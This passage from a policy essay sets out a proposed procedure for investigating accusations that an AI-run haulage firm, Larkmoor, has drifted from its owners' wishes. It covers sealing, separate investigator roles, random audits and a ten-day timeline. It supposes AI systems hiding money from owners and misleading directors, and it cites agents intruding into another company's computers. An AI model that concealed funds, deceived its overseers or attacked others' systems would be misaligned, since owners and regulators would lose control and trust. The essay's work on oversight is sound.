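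Three consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. In April 2014 the appeals court ordered the entire file unsealed, holding that a company's fear for its reputation does not override the public's right to see court records. The court said trade secrets might justify sealing parts of a file. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2014), the company then revealed itself as Ergobaby, which makes products for young children.

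Notice gave Ergobaby time to stop the report. But secrecy weakened its victory, because readers of the redacted opinion could not tell whether a judge had protected an innocent company or suppressed a true warning about a baby's death. The appeals court also pointed out that nobody can challenge the sealing of a document whose existence is secret.

The case supports a confidential first stage that is short and leaves a public record. An overseer might keep the names of accused firms private for ten business days, but publish how many complaints it has open, how old they are and how many it has closed. A second agency should hold copies of the complaints, so that the overseer can't lose one unnoticed. Confidentiality should bind the overseer but not the accuser, who may need to warn people. If Pellgate takes its accusation to the newspapers, Larkmoor should be able to have the overseer publish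 the investigation's status.

### Choosing the investigators and the firms

One person should make the accusation, another should assess the evidence, and a third should decide the penalty. Judge Lin's findings about the Pentagon show what can go wrong when the person negotiating with a company also writes the risk assessment. Separating the roles means a lying accuser has to mislead both an assessor and a decider, who can question each other. It also causes some delay for honest accusers. The protection is weaker than it looks if the assessor and the decider ask the same AI model to read the firm's logs, because they may then share its mistakes.

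Overseers should also pick some firms to audit at random. Suppose an office audits 200 hauliers a year by lottery and ten because of complaints. If Pellgate's sales staff then tell a supermarket that Larkmoor is under investigation, the supermarket learns very little, because most audits are random. Random audits would also help measure how common drift is. If two of the 200 had drifted, the rate would be about 1%, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 3.6%, which is imprecise but much better than a guess. However, random audits leave staff less time for complaints, so a true warning may have to wait.

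The same audits provide firms to compare with the accused. If a third of innocent hauliers keep a reserve account outside the quarterly summary, Larkmoor's account is hardly evidence against it. AI-run firms are harder to compare because many may buy their systems from the same developer. If a fault in a shared model led every haulier to hide money, Larkmoor would look normal. Comparison shows only whether a firm is unusual, so the investigator must still ask whether it did what its owners wanted.

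### If the drift is real

Ten business days is a long time to wait for a reply if the accusation is true. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents began their intrusion into Hugging Face fourteen days after the first internal alert. An overseer who waited ten business days from that alert would have been about to decide when the intrusion began.

Early restrictions should match the strength of the evidence and what the restrictions cost. If Larkmoor's systems were hiding $4 million over three months, they would be hiding about $44,000 a day from the owners. Suppose a director could prevent this by approving every large payment, at a cost of $1,500 a day in lost time. The restriction is worth imposing if the probability of drift is above about 3.4%. Pellgate's word alone puts the probability under 2%, which is not enough, but a bank record that nobody has explained would be. Suspending Larkmoor's contracts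 costs far more, so it needs much stronger evidence.

Some dangers, such as systems attacking other companies' computers, justify acting within the hour. In those cases, the overseer should act first and hear the firm's side within a few days. Any emergency restriction should expire unless the decider renews it with written reasons, because officials have little incentive to finish an investigation if the restriction stays in place by default.

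### A proposed procedure, applied to Larkmoor

What follows is a proposal. No regulator uses it, and nobody has tested it. The times are business days.

1. **Day 0, intake.** A Pellgate director signs a complaint about the second account and attaches the list of payments. The form asks how Pellgate got the list, what it stands to gain and which of Larkmoor's records its staff have read. The last answer will make it easier to establish later what Pellgate knew. A clerk enters the complaint in a tamper-evident log and combines it with any others about the same account.
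2. **Day 1, outside records.** An assessor who has had no dealings with either company asks the bank for the account's history, and asks Larkmoor's auditor for any fingerprint of a board approval. She does this before telling Larkmoor, in case its systems have something to hide.
3. **Day 2, notice.** She writes to the five directors personally, not to an address that the AI manages. She names the account, the dates and the alleged fault, and says that a competitor made the complaint.
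4. **Days 3 to 5, the reply.** The board sends the minutes, which match the auditor's fingerprint and the bank's records. She also questions the directors separately, in case the AI misled them before they voted. If the minutes had not appeared by day 5, a decider could have required a director to approve large payments.
5. **Days 6 to 8, comparison.** She checks how other hauliers from the random audits report their fuel reserves, and writes up her findings, including anything she could not establish.
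6. **Day 10, decision.** The decider closes the complaint. The clearance lists the account, the period and the records that the assessor examined, and does not certify that Larkmoor's systems are sound in general. Larkmoor chooses whether to publish it, unless Pellgate has already gone public, in which case the office publishes it at once.

The office then holds a separate proceeding, with a different decider, to consider whether Pellgate lied. If the director wrote truthfully that nobody at Pellgate had seen Larkmoor's annual accounts or had an easy way to get them, the matter ends. If the accounts were in Pellgate's files with instructions to staff not to open them, Pellgate pays a penalty based on the value of the supermarket contract. For the next few years, the office also acts on Pellgate's complaints only if they include evidence.

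If the board had never approved the account, the decider would have restricted the payments, told the forty owners and published the finding. Pellgate would have owed nothing, no matter how much it wanted the contract.

If Pellgate complains about the same account again in the autumn, the clerk replies with the earlier clearance and asks what is new. A document the assessor never saw is enough to reopen the file, but a longer press release is not.
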